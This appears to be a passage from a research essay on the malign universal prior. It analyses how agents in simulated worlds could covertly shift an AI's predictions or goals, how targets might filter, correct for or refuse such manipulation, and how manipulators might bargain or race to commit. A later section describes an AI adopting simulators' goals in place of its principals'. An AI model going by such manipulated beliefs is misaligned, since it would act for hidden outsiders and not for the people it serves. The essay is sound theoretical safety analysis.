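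The correction can make manipulation more attractive. Suppose a manipulator values each change in the target's probability in proportion to its size, with $V/c$ at 10,000. Against a target who foresees nothing, each new manipulator shifts the probability less than the one before, and entry stops at about 1,239 manipulators. Against a target who subtracts exactly the expected number, each manipulator's contribution counts as much as if it were the only one, so it's worth almost five times its cost however many others take part, and all 1,048,576 agents manipulate. The target must then estimate their total weight almost perfectly. If it underestimates by 0.1%, it leaves 1,049 units of their weight in place, more than the honest hypothesis has, and gives 0 a probability of 75%.

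In Holmström's model, if managers' ability stays constant, their effort falls towards zero, because employers learn their ability from years of output and one more good year barely changes the estimate. A target can't count on manipulators' effort falling in the same way, because manipulators who match the data perfectly give it nothing to learn from before the critical prediction. Employers also have their own information about how able managers usually are and how much they dislike effort, while a target has to estimate the number of manipulators using the same prior they have manipulated. Subtracting the expected manipulation is also a filter, since it discounts hypotheses that contain manipulators, so even a perfect correction wouldn't produce a no-manipulation equilibrium.

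### When the target isn't sure

In a related model, foresight removes the incentive to manipulate. Huang and Shoham (2014), in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, study a market whose price serves as an estimate of an event's probability. Their manipulator wants the final price to be as high as possible and doesn't mind losing money, like a researcher up for tenure who bets that their own paper will attract many citations. The manipulator trades first, and an honest trader then sets the final price. If she knows he is a manipulator, she ignores his trade. If she suspects nothing, he pretends to have the most favourable evidence possible. If she is unsure, he chooses at random which of the most favourable kinds of evidence to claim, because honest traders might have the very best kind so rarely that claiming it would reveal him as a manipulator.

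Suppose the event has a probability of 50%. An honest first trader is equally likely to have good news, which justifies a price of 80%, or bad news, which justifies 20%. The second trader has no information of her own and thinks there is a 50% chance that the first is a manipulator. When she sees a price of 80%, the chance that it reflects real good news is only one in three, so she sets the price at 60%. Her suspicion reduces the manipulator's gain from 30 points to 10 but doesn't eliminate it. It also hurts honest traders, because real good news now moves the price by only 10 points.

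The honest trader loses nothing by ignoring a known manipulator, whose trade contains no information. Holmström's employers can't ignore output because it is their only evidence about a particular manager. A user of the universal prior is most like the unsure trader. Before the critical prediction, a manipulator's program and the honest hypothesis have the same record, so a target who ignored every hypothesis that might be false would also lose true predictions.

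For markets where nobody suspects manipulation, Huang and Shoham propose limiting how far the price can move in one round. A manipulator's extreme claim then takes more rounds to express than most honest evidence, so in their simulations the honest traders usually finish first, and the market can stop at that point. A similar limit would be hard to impose on the universal prior, because a manipulator may need to falsify only one bit.

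Manipulators may also foresee the target's precautions. In the discussion of *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a participant compares a manipulating hypothesis to one of ten experts who advise a government. Without building a copy of the government, the expert can guess which signals it uses to decide whom to trust and where the other experts are weak. If the government changes its signals, the expert can try to guess the new ones.

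### Three ways to make a decision

A target could instead keep its beliefs and refuse to act as manipulators want. Whether this makes sense depends on how the target makes decisions. The main theories of decision-making disagree about a puzzle devised by the physicist William Newcomb. A player faces a clear box containing \$1,000 and a closed box, and may take either the closed box alone or both. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put \$1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

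Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. The player can't change whether the money is already in the closed box, so a causal player takes both boxes. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news. Taking only the closed box is strong evidence that it is full, so an evidential player does that. Players who take only the closed box receive \$990,000 on average, while those who take both receive \$11,000.

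Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced, evaluates whole policies, each of which states what the agent will do in every situation it might encounter. An updateless agent finds the policy that looks best given its beliefs before it has observed anything, then follows it even if an observation makes a different action look better. Such an agent also takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

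In *Pitfalls of building UDT agents* (2025), Cole Wyeth describes a case in which evidential and updateless agents act differently. Omega, a perfect predictor, flips a coin. On tails it offers the agent \$10. On heads it pays \$1,000, but only if the agent would have turned down the \$10 on tails. An evidential agent who sees tails takes the \$10, since the chance of \$1,000 is gone. An updateless agent turns it down because, before the flip, a policy of refusing is worth \$500 on average and accepting is worth only \$5.

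### Refusal as a policy

Manipulators can influence a target with threats. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* compares this to an argument for belief in God, in which a thinking being should suspect that another thinking being made it, and should do what its creator wants or face punishment. Suppose manipulators simulate a target and punish it in the simulation unless it gives up something valuable. In the running example, the target is 1,024 times as likely to be in a simulation as in reality. If it treats these odds as fixed, it will give in if the punishment is more than about a thousandth as bad as giving in would be in reality.

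A commenter on that post replies that the odds aren't fixed, because manipulators simulate a target only if they expect to gain something from it, and they leave it alone if it would refuse. By this argument, a target who is sure to refuse can be almost certain that nobody is simulating it for this purpose. The commenter compares the target to a player in Newcomb's problem who is sure to take one box, and so can be almost certain that the predictor didn't expect it to take both.

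The commenter also sketches a formal version. A manipulator is malign towards a target if the target, given its data, is more likely to be in that manipulator's simulation than in the real world. The probability of the simulation depends on how the target's decision procedure would respond to being simulated. If we suppose that the procedure ignores the simulation, and that anyone predicting the target predicts this, then the manipulator has no reason to simulate the target, and that probability is zero. The commenter admits that nobody has worked out a formal theory of such suppositions.

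This kind of refusal could support a no-manipulation equilibrium because manipulators who foresee it don't add manipulation to the prior, whereas a filter removes manipulation that is already there. The target can then keep using the unfiltered prior and never has to act on its policy. This can work even for a single target if manipulators can tell which targets have the policy. Otherwise, about 90% of targets need to have it before manipulation stops, the same fraction as with a filter.

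The commenter concedes that causal and evidential agents may be vulnerable. A causal agent's expectations can be self-fulfilling. If it is confident that manipulators are simulating it, it gives in, and manipulators who foresee this have a reason to simulate it. They have no reason to start if they foresee that it will refuse, which it does when it is confident that they aren't simulating it. An evidential agent may do better than the commenter allows, because its refusal would be good evidence that nobody is simulating it, just as taking one box is good evidence of the million dollars. It gives in only if it has already seen proof that it is in a simulation, as it takes the \$10 after seeing tails.

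Rewards are harder to refuse than threats of punishment, because a target known to refuse misses the reward that manipulators offer in the simulation. The universal prior gives the manipulators' worlds 1,024 times as much weight as the target's own. A target who accepts those weights and cares about what happens in the manipulators' worlds should give in for any reward worth more than about a thousandth of what it loses by giving in. An updateless agent can reach the same conclusion, because it judges each policy by the same prior.

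| | Newcomb's problem | Omega's coin, after tails | Threat from simulators | Large reward from simulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | takes both boxes | takes the \$10 | gives in if it thinks it is simulated | accepts if it thinks it is simulated |
| Evidential | takes one box | takes the \$10 | refuses unless it has proof of simulation | accepts |
| Updateless | takes one box | refuses | refuses | accepts |

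The entries for threats and rewards assume that manipulators can predict the target and will leave it alone if it would refuse. But manipulators may have to run a simulation to find out whether the target would refuse, so a target could be in a simulation whatever its policy.

### A policy also needs beliefs

Another commenter objects that a target needs a model of its situation to choose a policy, and needs a prior to get that model. If manipulators have corrupted the prior, they have corrupted the model too. In textbook problems the player knows exactly how the predictor works, but a real agent has to learn what kind of world it is in. The commenter asks what it could mean for an agent to ignore a simulation that its own world model predicts.

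The objection is strongest when manipulators make no demands. Suppose a target asks whether a dam will hold. It will, but manipulators want the target to leave the valley, so they make the dam burst in their simulation. The target then expects a flood and has good reason to leave, even though no one has threatened it. To refuse, it would have to know that this particular belief came from manipulators. If its policy were to stay whenever it expected a flood, manipulators who foresaw this would have no reason to fake one, but the target would drown in the first real flood.

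The objector's example involves no simulators. An agent's world model suddenly predicts that most of its available actions will be followed by a catastrophe, with no further explanation for the agent to be suspicious of. The commenter's reply covers threats that the target can recognise as attempts to influence it. For false predictions about ordinary matters, the reply relies on a filter, and specifying that filter remains a problem.

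### Agents who are still learning their goals

An updateless agent has another reason to ignore simulators. In an early forum discussion of Christiano's argument, one participant thought that a rational agent might well conclude that a superintelligence is almost certainly simulating it. But an updateless agent chooses one policy for all its copies, inside and outside the simulation, and the copies outside have far more influence on the universe, so it should act as if it were outside. The participant added that an agent can reach the same conclusion without the full updateless theory by multiplying probabilities by stakes, the method Matolcsi later recommended.

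Matolcsi mentions an exception. Simulators in a huge universe could reward simulated beings with resources outside the simulation, and these might be worth more than everything in a small real universe. He doesn't think this changes the argument much, because the decisions of whoever really lives in the huge universe matter even more. The argument also assumes that the agent cares about results wherever they occur. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists preferences about oneself in particular as an unsolved problem, because an agent who thinks them through won't endorse keeping them. The importance of its other copies does little to reassure a target that mainly wants to avoid being punished itself.

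The participant who gave the argument from influence also objected that the argument assumes the agent already knows what it values. An AI that learns its goals by watching a person may conclude that the person is an imitation who wants whatever the simulators want. If the imitation behaves exactly like the original, the AI cannot tell from behavior which of them it is watching.

This could also affect an AI in the real world, because it has the same data as the simulated ones. If it gives most of its probability to the imitation, it will adopt the simulators' goals, even though the person in front of it is real and nobody has touched its sensors. Another participant thought that only the simulated AIs could be affected, because simulators can't tamper with anything outside their simulation, and an AI in the real world that ignores simulation hypotheses should learn the right goals. But the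 AI would need a filter to ignore the imitation.

The AI can't resolve this by weighing the stakes either, because it needs goals to determine what is at stake. Suppose that by human standards a decision outside the simulation matters a million times as much as one inside. By the goals attributed to the imitation, what happens inside the simulation might matter a million times as much as it does by human standards. The stakes would then be equal, and the odds of 1,024 to 1 would tip the AI's decision in favour of the simulators. The AI would need a common scale for the two sets of goals, and it can't get one by watching the person.

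People who rely on someone else's predictions have a related problem. In Matolcsi's story of the oracle that advises surrender to the aliens, a farmer whose planet the aliens have taken complains that nobody would simulate the life of a poor farmer just to influence an oracle. The oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed, but it believes the simulation contains only itself and its observations. The farmer knows he exists, so he has evidence against such a simulation that the oracle lacks. So even if everyone who consults the oracle has resolved to refuse simulators, its advice can still be what the simulators want.

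### Each side has to respond to the other

Refusal protects a target only if manipulators respond to it. Some may simulate and punish targets regardless, because they have committed to doing so or because they can't predict who will refuse. An updateless target can't prevent these simulations, so its policy affects only what happens in them. With the weights in the example, it should give in to a punishment larger than a thousandth of its loss, as the causal agent does.

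Christiano's condition for successful randomising applies in the other direction. Manipulators gain influence only if the target's predictions depend on what the manipulators will do. With the exact universal prior this holds automatically, since the prior includes the output of every program. A real target has only an approximation. If it can't predict a particular civilisation, its beliefs about that civilisation will be the same whether or not the civilisation manipulates, so manipulating would waste resources.

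A target differs most from Holmström's employers in what it can observe. The employers can't see effort, but they see output, which falls when effort falls. A target with a weak approximation may have nothing comparable to observe. It might still suspect manipulation on general grounds and distort its predictions for no reason, as Matolcsi's oracle could do if no simulator existed. But if it works through the incentives, it will see that nobody gains by manipulating an agent who can't detect the difference, and it can stop suspecting manipulation.

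Unequal computing power could therefore help the target. Manipulators who have simulated its world in detail probably know whether it would refuse and can adjust their plans accordingly. The target knows much less about what they would do, so it can hardly adjust to them, and a commitment to refuse should work better than a commitment to threaten. This advantage shrinks as the target gets better at predicting manipulators. If each side can predict the other, both have a reason to commit first, and if both do, the manipulators waste their resources and the target suffers whatever they threatened.

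### What an updateless target gives up

Wyeth doubts that anyone should build an updateless agent. In *Pitfalls of building UDT agents*, he describes updateless decision theory (UDT) as a willingness to accept losses in this universe for the sake of universes that don't exist, or at least aren't the one the agent lives in. An updateless agent that starts from the universal prior may have to accept such losses for the sake of every computable world. Wyeth calls such an agent malign in about the same sense as the prior itself.

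In the first section's example, program A has a weight of 1/8 and program C has 1/16, and the second observation eliminates C. An ordinary target then stops considering C. An updateless target still counts C's world half as much as A's when it chooses its policy, however long ago the evidence ruled C out. If anyone in C's world can predict the target and provide something it values, they can still make it an offer. They can do this without having matched the target's data, so the need to simulate its exact history deters them less.

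The debt can also grow if the demand is repeated. *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes an agent who pays Omega after losing a coin flip, because Omega would have rewarded a paying agent if the coin had landed the other way. A week later, Omega asks for payment again over the same flip. The agent's starting beliefs still give both outcomes a probability of one half, so the argument for paying is as good as before. If Omega asks for \$10 every week, the agent pays \$520 a year for a reward it knows it will never receive.

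Wyeth raises related objections in the 2025 essay *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, which concentrates on mistaken priors. Agents with different priors usually come to agree as evidence accumulates, which makes a bad starting point tolerable. An updateless agent lacks this protection because it keeps choosing policies by its original beliefs. In Wei Dai's version, those include its beliefs about mathematics, so an agent that was once wrong about a calculation might follow a foolish strategy forever.

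It also isn't clear which point in time the original beliefs should come from. Wyeth spent a week talking to updateless decision theorists and found that they disagreed about this. The strictest view uses beliefs from before the agent existed, because someone may have predicted its behaviour when deciding whether to create it. Those beliefs include nothing about the agent's world beyond what pure reason can establish. A target of manipulation would then have to choose its policy with only the universal prior to guide it and no evidence against any manipulator.

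Wyeth prefers an agent that applies evidential decision theory to policies, using everything it knows when it chooses. Such an agent could commit to taking one box before it meets the predictor, and to refusing threats before anyone makes them, without having to honour bargains it would have made when it knew less. He concedes that it has much the same problem if it can rewrite itself at the moment of its creation, when it knows almost nothing. Its designers could prevent it from changing its own code until it has learned more, or give it a prior that makes early commitments look unattractive. A target that commits late can ignore worlds that its evidence has ruled out. But manipulators whose predictions have all been correct so far still control 1,024/1,025 of the probability it will use to choose its policy.

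## Do agents who reason alike refrain together, or manipulate together?

An agent who manipulates the universal prior may well rely on it too. If the inhabitants of other worlds reason as this agent does, they will make the same decision about manipulation, and the agent may be one of their targets. This gives it a reason to refrain even if nobody threatens it and nobody could find out what it did. The argument depends on correlated decision procedures, which are similar enough that one agent's choice is evidence of what the others choose, or even determines what they choose.

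### Twins and twenty friends

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets \$3, and if both defect, each gets \$1. If only one defects, the defector gets \$5 and the other gets nothing. Each player gets more by defecting, no matter what the other does, so two players who consider only the effects of their own choice end up with \$1 each.

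Now suppose the other player is an exact copy in the same situation. Two copies of a deterministic reasoner make the same choice, so the only possible outcomes are \$3 each and \$1 each. A player who takes this into account cooperates.

Douglas Hofstadter, in *Metamagical Themas* (1985), extends the argument to people who are merely similar. He wrote to twenty friends and asked each for one letter, C or D, which he would play against the letters of the other nineteen with the payoffs above. If everyone sent C, each would get \$57, and if everyone sent D, each would get \$19. Hofstadter reasoned that a valid argument must convince every rational thinker, just as two schoolchildren at opposite ends of a country both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. He concluded that rational players will all send the same letter, so each only has to ask which letter is better if everyone sends it. He called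 people who reason this way superrational.

Fourteen of his friends defected and six cooperated, so the defectors earned \$43 each and the cooperators \$15. One defector, Scott Buresh, felt inclined to cooperate about a third of the time. He assumed that he was typical and that about a third of the others would cooperate, and he calculated that he would earn about three times as much by defecting against such a group. He treated his inclination as evidence of what the others would do, but didn't treat his final decision the same way.

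### Cooperation between worlds

Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) applies superrationality to agents who can never meet. A large enough universe contains many agents who think about such dilemmas in similar ways, and some of them care about what happens far away. Each can sometimes advance another's goals with little loss to its own. An agent that does so has evidence that others do too, and that some of them are helping it.

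This works even if no two agents can help each other. Oesterheld imagines six players in a circle, who can each keep \$2 or give \$5 to the next player. Nobody can directly reward or punish the player who gives to them. But if they all reason alike, they either all keep \$2 or all receive \$5. In the same way, A might be able to mislead B, B to mislead C, and C to mislead A. B can't retaliate against A, but if A refrains, A has evidence that C refrains too.

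Oesterheld also discusses an argument by Paul Almond that resembles the case of the prior. A civilisation that doesn't want to be in a simulation has a reason not to simulate others, because its decision is evidence about what other civilisations decide, including any that could be simulating it. Oesterheld adds that the effect may be negligible if one civilisation can run far more simulations than there are unsimulated civilisations. Most civilisations would then be simulated even if only a few ran simulations. The same problem arises with the prior, since a small fraction of the agents can control most of the posterior.

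Superrational restraint doesn't satisfy the Nash condition. In the running example, where the prize is 10,000 times the cost, an agent who manipulates while everyone else refrains receives almost ten times what it spends. Fourny (2017) notes that taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem fits Nash's framework, in which an agent's choice is independent of the past, while taking one box belongs to a different framework. Universal restraint also belongs to that second framework, since it is stable only if each agent who considers manipulating imagines similar agents doing the same.

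### One probability for everyone

Suppose that all 1,048,576 agents in the running example are perfectly correlated. Whatever probability $p$ of manipulating one of them chooses, they all choose, so the number who manipulate is $n = pN$. Let $D$ be what each agent would lose as a target if manipulators had the entire posterior, and suppose that smaller shares do proportionally less harm. An agent's expected gain is

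$$p\left(\frac{Vw}{h+nw} - c\right) - Ds \;=\; \left(\frac{V}{N} - D\right)s - \frac{n}{N}\,c$$

First suppose that the agents aren't targets themselves, so $D$ is zero. Multiplying by $N$ gives their total gain, $Vs - nc$. One more manipulator adds $Vhw/(h+nw)^2$ to the total prize and $c$ to the total cost. The best number makes these equal:

$$h + nw = \sqrt{\frac{Vhw}{c}}$$

In units of $w$, the right-hand side is $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 1{,}024} = 3{,}200$. Subtracting the honest hypothesis's 1,024 units leaves 2,176 manipulators, who hold 2,176/3,200, or 68%, of the posterior. Each agent manipulates with a probability of about 0.2%.

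Under free entry, 8,976 agents manipulate and hold 90%, but together they spend as much as they gain. Correlated agents take account of how each manipulator reduces what the others receive, so they stop much earlier and make a total profit of 4,624 times the cost of an attempt. They manipulate less only because it is more profitable. (Independent manipulators who share one goal stop at the same number.)

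Now suppose that the agents are targets too. Manipulation by everyone with a small probability now brings each agent a prize of only $V/N - D$ for every unit of $s$. The first manipulator adds the most to $s$, about $w/h$, so if the first isn't worthwhile, no number of manipulators is. Complete restraint is best if

$$(V - ND)\,\frac{w}{h} \le c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad D \ge \frac{V - ch/w}{N} = \frac{10{,}000 - 1{,}024}{1{,}048{,}576}\,c \approx 0.0086c$$

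An agent therefore refrains if full manipulation would make it lose more than about a hundredth of what it spends on a single attempt. The threshold is low because each agent would receive only $V/N$, or about $0.0095c$, if all of them manipulated and took the whole prize.

More generally, if all the targets belong to the correlated group and manipulators gain no more from a target than the target loses, then $D$ is at least $V/N$. In that case, the agents do best to refrain, however few resources an attempt takes. If some of the prize comes from outsiders, the agents may choose to manipulate. The table assumes that targets lose exactly what manipulators gain from them.

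| Part of the prize that comes from members | Loss to each member, $D$ | Number who manipulate, $n$ | Manipulated share, $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 2,176 | 68% |
| 50% | 0.0048c | 1,239 | 55% |
| 80% | 0.0076c | 407 | 28% |
| 90% | 0.0086c | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.0095c | 0 | 0% |

### Weaker correlation

Real agents wouldn't be exact copies. Oesterheld measures how strongly two agents' choices are correlated by how much more likely one is to cooperate if the other does than if it doesn't. If each agent has an 80% chance of making the same choice as the other, the difference is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. In a two-player game where each player can keep a small reward or give the other a larger one, giving is then worthwhile only if the larger reward is more than $1/0.6 = 5/3$ times the smaller.

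The running model has a similar rule. Suppose every agent starts out refraining completely, and let $r$ be the amount by which each other agent's probability of manipulating rises per unit increase in one agent's own. The smaller $r$ is, the less harm the agent expects from the others, so the loss needed to make it refrain rises to about $0.0086c/r$. That loss is $0.014c$ when $r$ is 0.6 and $0.86c$ when $r$ is 0.01, so fairly weak correlations could deter manipulation. But if $r$ is one in a million, an agent has to stand to lose about $8{,}600c$, which is most of the prize.

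The target does worse if some agents aren't correlated with the rest at all. Suppose 99% of the agents reason alike and refrain, while the other 10,486 consider only the effects of their own choices. With a prize of 10,000 times the cost, 8,976 of these independent agents will manipulate in place of those who refrain, and will hold 90% of the posterior, exactly as if nobody had refrained.

A few agents who manipulate the prior can undo the restraint of everyone else. Ordinary cooperation doesn't have this problem, because one agent's help doesn't cancel another's. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of agents might not correlate with us at all. If a billion others do, and our cooperation makes each of them 1% more likely to cooperate, we can still expect 10 million more cooperators, who benefit from one another's help however many agents defect.

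Many agents could decide independently of one another. Oesterheld cites a 2014 survey in which about 30% of professional philosophers favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and about 20% favoured taking one. Agents who follow causal decision theory and can rewrite themselves would choose to cooperate with later copies of themselves, because their choice now affects those copies. They have no such reason to cooperate with agents in other worlds, who aren't copies of their future selves.

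Learning what others will do can also break the correlation between their choices and one's own. In one of Oesterheld's stories, a player in a game like Hofstadter's is about to post a card marked C when a postal worker, whose predictions are almost always right, reveals that 18 of the 19 others will defect. The player's own choice is then hardly any new evidence about the others, and the reason to cooperate disappears. The postal worker tells every player much the same thing, so nearly everybody defects. They would have done better if they had known nothing or had committed before they heard the prediction.

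People seem to cooperate less when they know what the other player did. In an experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky that Oesterheld cites, players defected 97% of the time when they knew the other had defected, 84% when they knew the other had cooperated, and only 63% when they didn't know. Superrational reasoning would explain this pattern, although the usual explanation is that people are irrational. Oesterheld doubts that most people have strong intuitions of this kind in everyday life.

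Manipulators may have this dangerous knowledge because they simulate their targets. If a civilisation has watched a target decide whether to manipulate others, its own decision is no longer evidence about that target. But the agents who could manipulate the civilisation are probably in worlds that are simpler or have more computing power, so it may be unable to simulate them. Its decision is therefore probably still correlated with theirs, and this is the correlation that matters most for restraint.

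### Agents who have little to fear

The threshold of $0.0086c$ assumes that everyone is equally exposed, but agents in simple worlds are harder to manipulate. Oesterheld models a similar inequality as a ladder of players, each of whom can keep \$2 or give \$5 to the next player down. Players who don't know their position should give, since each probably has someone above who reasons the same way. A player who learns they are at the top should keep the \$2, since no one gives to them. The second player foresees this and keeps the money too, and so on down the ladder.

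An agent who doesn't know its position has a strong reason to refrain from manipulation. If an exposed agent would lose as much from full manipulation as from one attempt, then $D$ equals $c$. An agent who thinks its chance of being exposed is at least 1 in 116 then expects to lose more than $0.0086c$, so complete restraint is its best policy. An updateless agent can keep to this policy after learning its position, because it judges policies by its earlier beliefs.

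Other agents may learn that they are safe before they decide whether to manipulate. In Christiano's story, the inhabitants discover how simple their physics is before they plan a manipulation. If agents who know they are safe correlate only with one another, they will choose what agents who aren't targets would choose. In the running example, 0.2% of the agents are enough to supply the 2,176 manipulators who then take 68% of the posterior.

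The exposed agents may then have less reason to refrain, because much of the damage has already happened and their own manipulation would add less to it. They now refrain only if each would lose at least about $0.02c$ under full manipulation, more than twice the original threshold.

Oesterheld argues that strong agents should still help weak ones, even those who can never help them in return. If an agent excludes the weak, its choice is evidence that stronger agents exclude it. This argument fails for an agent who is certain that nobody is stronger. But targets use different universal computers, so the strongest manipulator of one group could be easy for another agent to manipulate, and the ranking by strength may be partly circular.

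Oesterheld also suggests that inhabitants of very simple worlds might be slow to believe in other worlds. In a complicated universe, a theory in which every possible universe exists may be simpler than a theory with only that one. In a simple universe, the theory with only one universe may be simpler. Its inhabitants might then be superrational only towards their neighbours. They would have no reason to spare people in other universes, but also no reason to manipulate the priors of people they think don't exist.

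Researchers have continued to study unequal cases under the name evidential cooperation in large worlds. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists several papers on them, though the organisation doesn't currently treat the subject as a research priority.

### Shared goals and rival goals

So far, the correlated agents have competed for the prize. If they all want the same falsehood, each benefits from everyone's manipulation, and its expected gain (ignoring any loss as a target) becomes $Vs - pc$. If they all raise their probability $p$ of manipulating just enough to add one manipulator, $pc$ rises by only about a millionth of $c$, while $Vs$ rises by almost ten times as much even when nearly everyone is already manipulating. All 1,048,576 agents therefore manipulate, and $s$ is 99.9%.

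Correlation thus has opposite effects depending on what agents want. Agents with the same goal can manipulate only outsiders, so they welcome others making the same choice. This is a problem for the argument for restraint because very close copies reason most alike and usually share goals too. Correlation produces restraint only if agents reason alike but want different things. Oesterheld expects this to be common, since agents with the same decision theory can have very different values.

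An agent can't make an exception for itself just because its values differ from those of other agents. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who would like everyone to follow the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". His reasons are selfish, and another player, Dana, has the same sort of reasons to want a rule that exempts Dana. A manipulator that plans to be the only one has the same problem, because if its reasoning leads it to exempt itself, similar reasoning leads others to do the same.

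Some conflicts leave little to gain from cooperation. In another example, a queen wants only paperclips and a king in another universe wants only staples, and each has a hundred tons of steel. Neither can make anything for the other without giving up an equal amount of what they want. Similarly, if manipulators gain exactly what targets lose, restraint saves only what agents would have spent on manipulation. In the running example with free entry, each agent spends $0.0086c$ on average, wins the same amount from others and loses the same amount as a target, so if all refrained, each would save $0.0086c$ on average.

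There is more to gain when an outcome matters much more to others than to the target. By Oesterheld's reasoning, the target should then voluntarily give weight to the others' goals, in the hope that agents elsewhere do the same for it. This would shrink the prize for manipulation. In the running example, if targets gave potential manipulators 90% of what they wanted, the remaining prize would be 1,000 times the cost, and nobody would start manipulating. The target would have an accurate prior but would have given up most of what it was trying to protect.

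### A bargain among manipulators

Christiano expects agents to coordinate, but not to leave the prior alone. In his story, the civilisation finds that it has a large structural advantage and its main rivals are other manipulators. He thinks the manipulators would be reasonably likely to bargain early in their history to avoid wasting resources. They would then use just enough resources to ensure that together they dominate the posterior. In his exchange with X4vier, he added that he expects them to use this influence for compromise values, though he called this a minority view.

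If such a bargain ignores the targets' losses, it has the same solution as the correlated choice with $D$ at zero. The manipulated share under a bargain and under free entry is

$$s_{\text{bargain}} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{hc}{Vw}}, \qquad s_{\text{free entry}} = 1 - \frac{hc}{Vw}$$

When $V/c$ is 10,000, the bargain gives Christiano's manipulators 68% of the posterior instead of 90%, for less than a quarter of the resources. When $V/c$ is a million, the bargain gives them 97%, so they would dominate the posterior. But when $V/c$ is below 4,096, the most profitable bargain gives them less than half.

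The target may be worse off with fewer manipulators if they stop opposing one another. When 8,976 of them manipulate and half push each way, the target gives the true next bit a probability of 55%. If the manipulators bargained instead, 2,176 of them might all support the same falsehood, and the target would give the true bit a probability of only 32%. Competition wastes the manipulators' resources, but some of that waste protects the target because their opposing efforts offset each other.

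A compromise between the manipulators' values could also make the prize larger. If each manipulator expects to like the compromise almost as much as getting its own way, the situation is close to one where they share a goal, and everyone manipulates. Christiano's expectation of a dominant coalition is therefore more plausible if the compromise is good for most of the coalition's members than if it only divides a fixed prize among them, which gives each less reason to contribute.

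Whether a bargain leads to restraint depends largely on whether it includes the targets. Oesterheld recommends that all superrational agents adopt the same compromise goal, a weighted sum of all their goals. If this sum includes the targets' goals, manipulation makes sense only when manipulators gain more than targets lose. He argues that superrational agents can safely exclude only those who don't cooperate superrationally at all, because excluding anyone else is evidence that others will exclude them.

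Superrational agents could include targets in a bargain to spare one another and still mislead the targets who most need protection. People just discovering the universal prior may never have heard of superrationality, so they might not qualify as partners. Charlie Steiner's calculation suggested that the first user in a universe is also the easiest to single out.

### Programs that read each other

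Agents in different worlds can't sign a contract, but they might keep to a bargain if they could examine one another's reasoning. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium to describe such situations. Each player submits a computer program that takes the other player's program as input and chooses a move. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

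In the prisoner's dilemma, both players could submit this program: "If the other program has the same text as this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." The two programs match, so each player gets \$3. If one player switches to a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most \$1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even between selfish players who don't reason superrationally. The programs only have to compare texts, so neither has to run the other to predict what it will do.

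But two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, because neither player can get more than \$1 against the other. Equilibria can also be unequal. Suppose both players submit a program that, when the texts match, has the first player defect half the time and the second always cooperate. The first player gets \$4 on average and the second only \$1.50. The second can't do better by switching, because the first player's program would then defect and leave them with at most \$1. In general, almost any division can be an equilibrium if each player gets more than the other could limit them to.

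All agents could run a program that makes them refrain if everyone else runs it and manipulate otherwise. The program could instead make agents in the 2,176 simplest worlds manipulate and all the others refrain. If anyone deviates, everyone manipulates, and the manipulated share rises from 68% to 99.9%, so an exposed agent in a complicated world might accept 68% even though it would prefer universal restraint.

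Targets who can filter don't have to accept this. If filtering would lose them a tenth as much as full manipulation would, they won't tolerate a manipulated share above 10%, which in the running example allows about 114 manipulators. A good filter would therefore rule out the most exploitative arrangements even if no one ever used it, but a few agents could still manipulate so little that targets wouldn't bother to filter.

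Any version that requires the programs' text to match exactly is fragile. If one agent in a million had an extra space in its program, all the others would manipulate. A program could ignore small differences, but it would need a rule for deciding which differences matter. Being able to read one another's programs makes restraint possible, but it doesn't determine which program the agents should submit.

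### Norms or a race to commit

Andrew Critch is relatively optimistic about what agents would choose. In *Acausal normalcy* he discusses acausal trade, in which agents who can't interact each act on their reasoning about the other. He has proved theorems related to the feasibility of such trade, but he thinks what he calls acausal normalcy matters more for decisions than one-on-one deals. He also argues that agents can reason about each other more efficiently with arguments or proofs than with simulations. If two agents simulate each other, the simulations could go on forever, whereas a proof can cover both agents at once.

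A general norm against manipulation would suit many agents who don't know one another. Agents who want to manipulate to the optimal extent have to estimate the gain, the resources required, the number of rivals and everyone's weight, and those with different estimates would manipulate with different probabilities. Complete restraint requires none of these estimates, so it could serve as a Schelling point, an option that people choose because they expect others to find it obvious. But "always manipulate" is just as easy to state, and Oesterheld points out that agents in different worlds have no shared conventions to help them choose.

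In the discussion of *Acausal normalcy*, a commenter who compared Critch's view with Oesterheld's supposed that agents who try to exploit a norm would no longer be counted among the cooperators. In the case of the prior, others would then no longer refrain from manipulating them. This could deter an agent who is vulnerable to manipulation, but it would hardly deter an agent in a very simple world who has little to fear from it.

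Another commenter on *Acausal normalcy* doubted that established norms would protect newcomers. The commenter compared humanity to unprepared explorers entering a jungle whose inhabitants may already be in equilibrium with one another, under norms that might allow them to eat the explorers. Critch doesn't claim that acausal normalcy solves the problem of human survival. A norm among manipulators could limit their competition for a new target without protecting the target.

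Daniel Kokotajlo's idea of a commitment race gives a more pessimistic answer. Agents who can foresee one another's commitments may all want to commit first, because whoever commits later has to adapt. In the unequal equilibrium above, if one player is visibly committed to the \$4 share, the other has to choose between \$1.50 and \$1. If both commit to taking the \$4 share before either knows what the other has done, their programs don't match and each gets \$1.

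The race to commit also discourages careful thought. If an agent studies its rival and finds that the rival has already committed, its best response may be to give in. An agent can avoid this by committing without looking, but it may then commit to something disastrous. Superrational agents would want to take this risk into account, since their own haste is evidence that others are hasty too, but they would still be vulnerable to rivals who don't reason that way.

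In the running example, an agent gains by committing early to manipulation if others foresee this and stay out. Once 8,976 agents have committed, no other agent has a reason to join. But if 100,000 commit at the same time, before any can find out about the others, together they hold 99% of the posterior and each gets back only about a tenth of what it spends. Almost all of them would have preferred that everyone refrain, including those who were never targets.

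## Can agents who all use the universal prior model one another?

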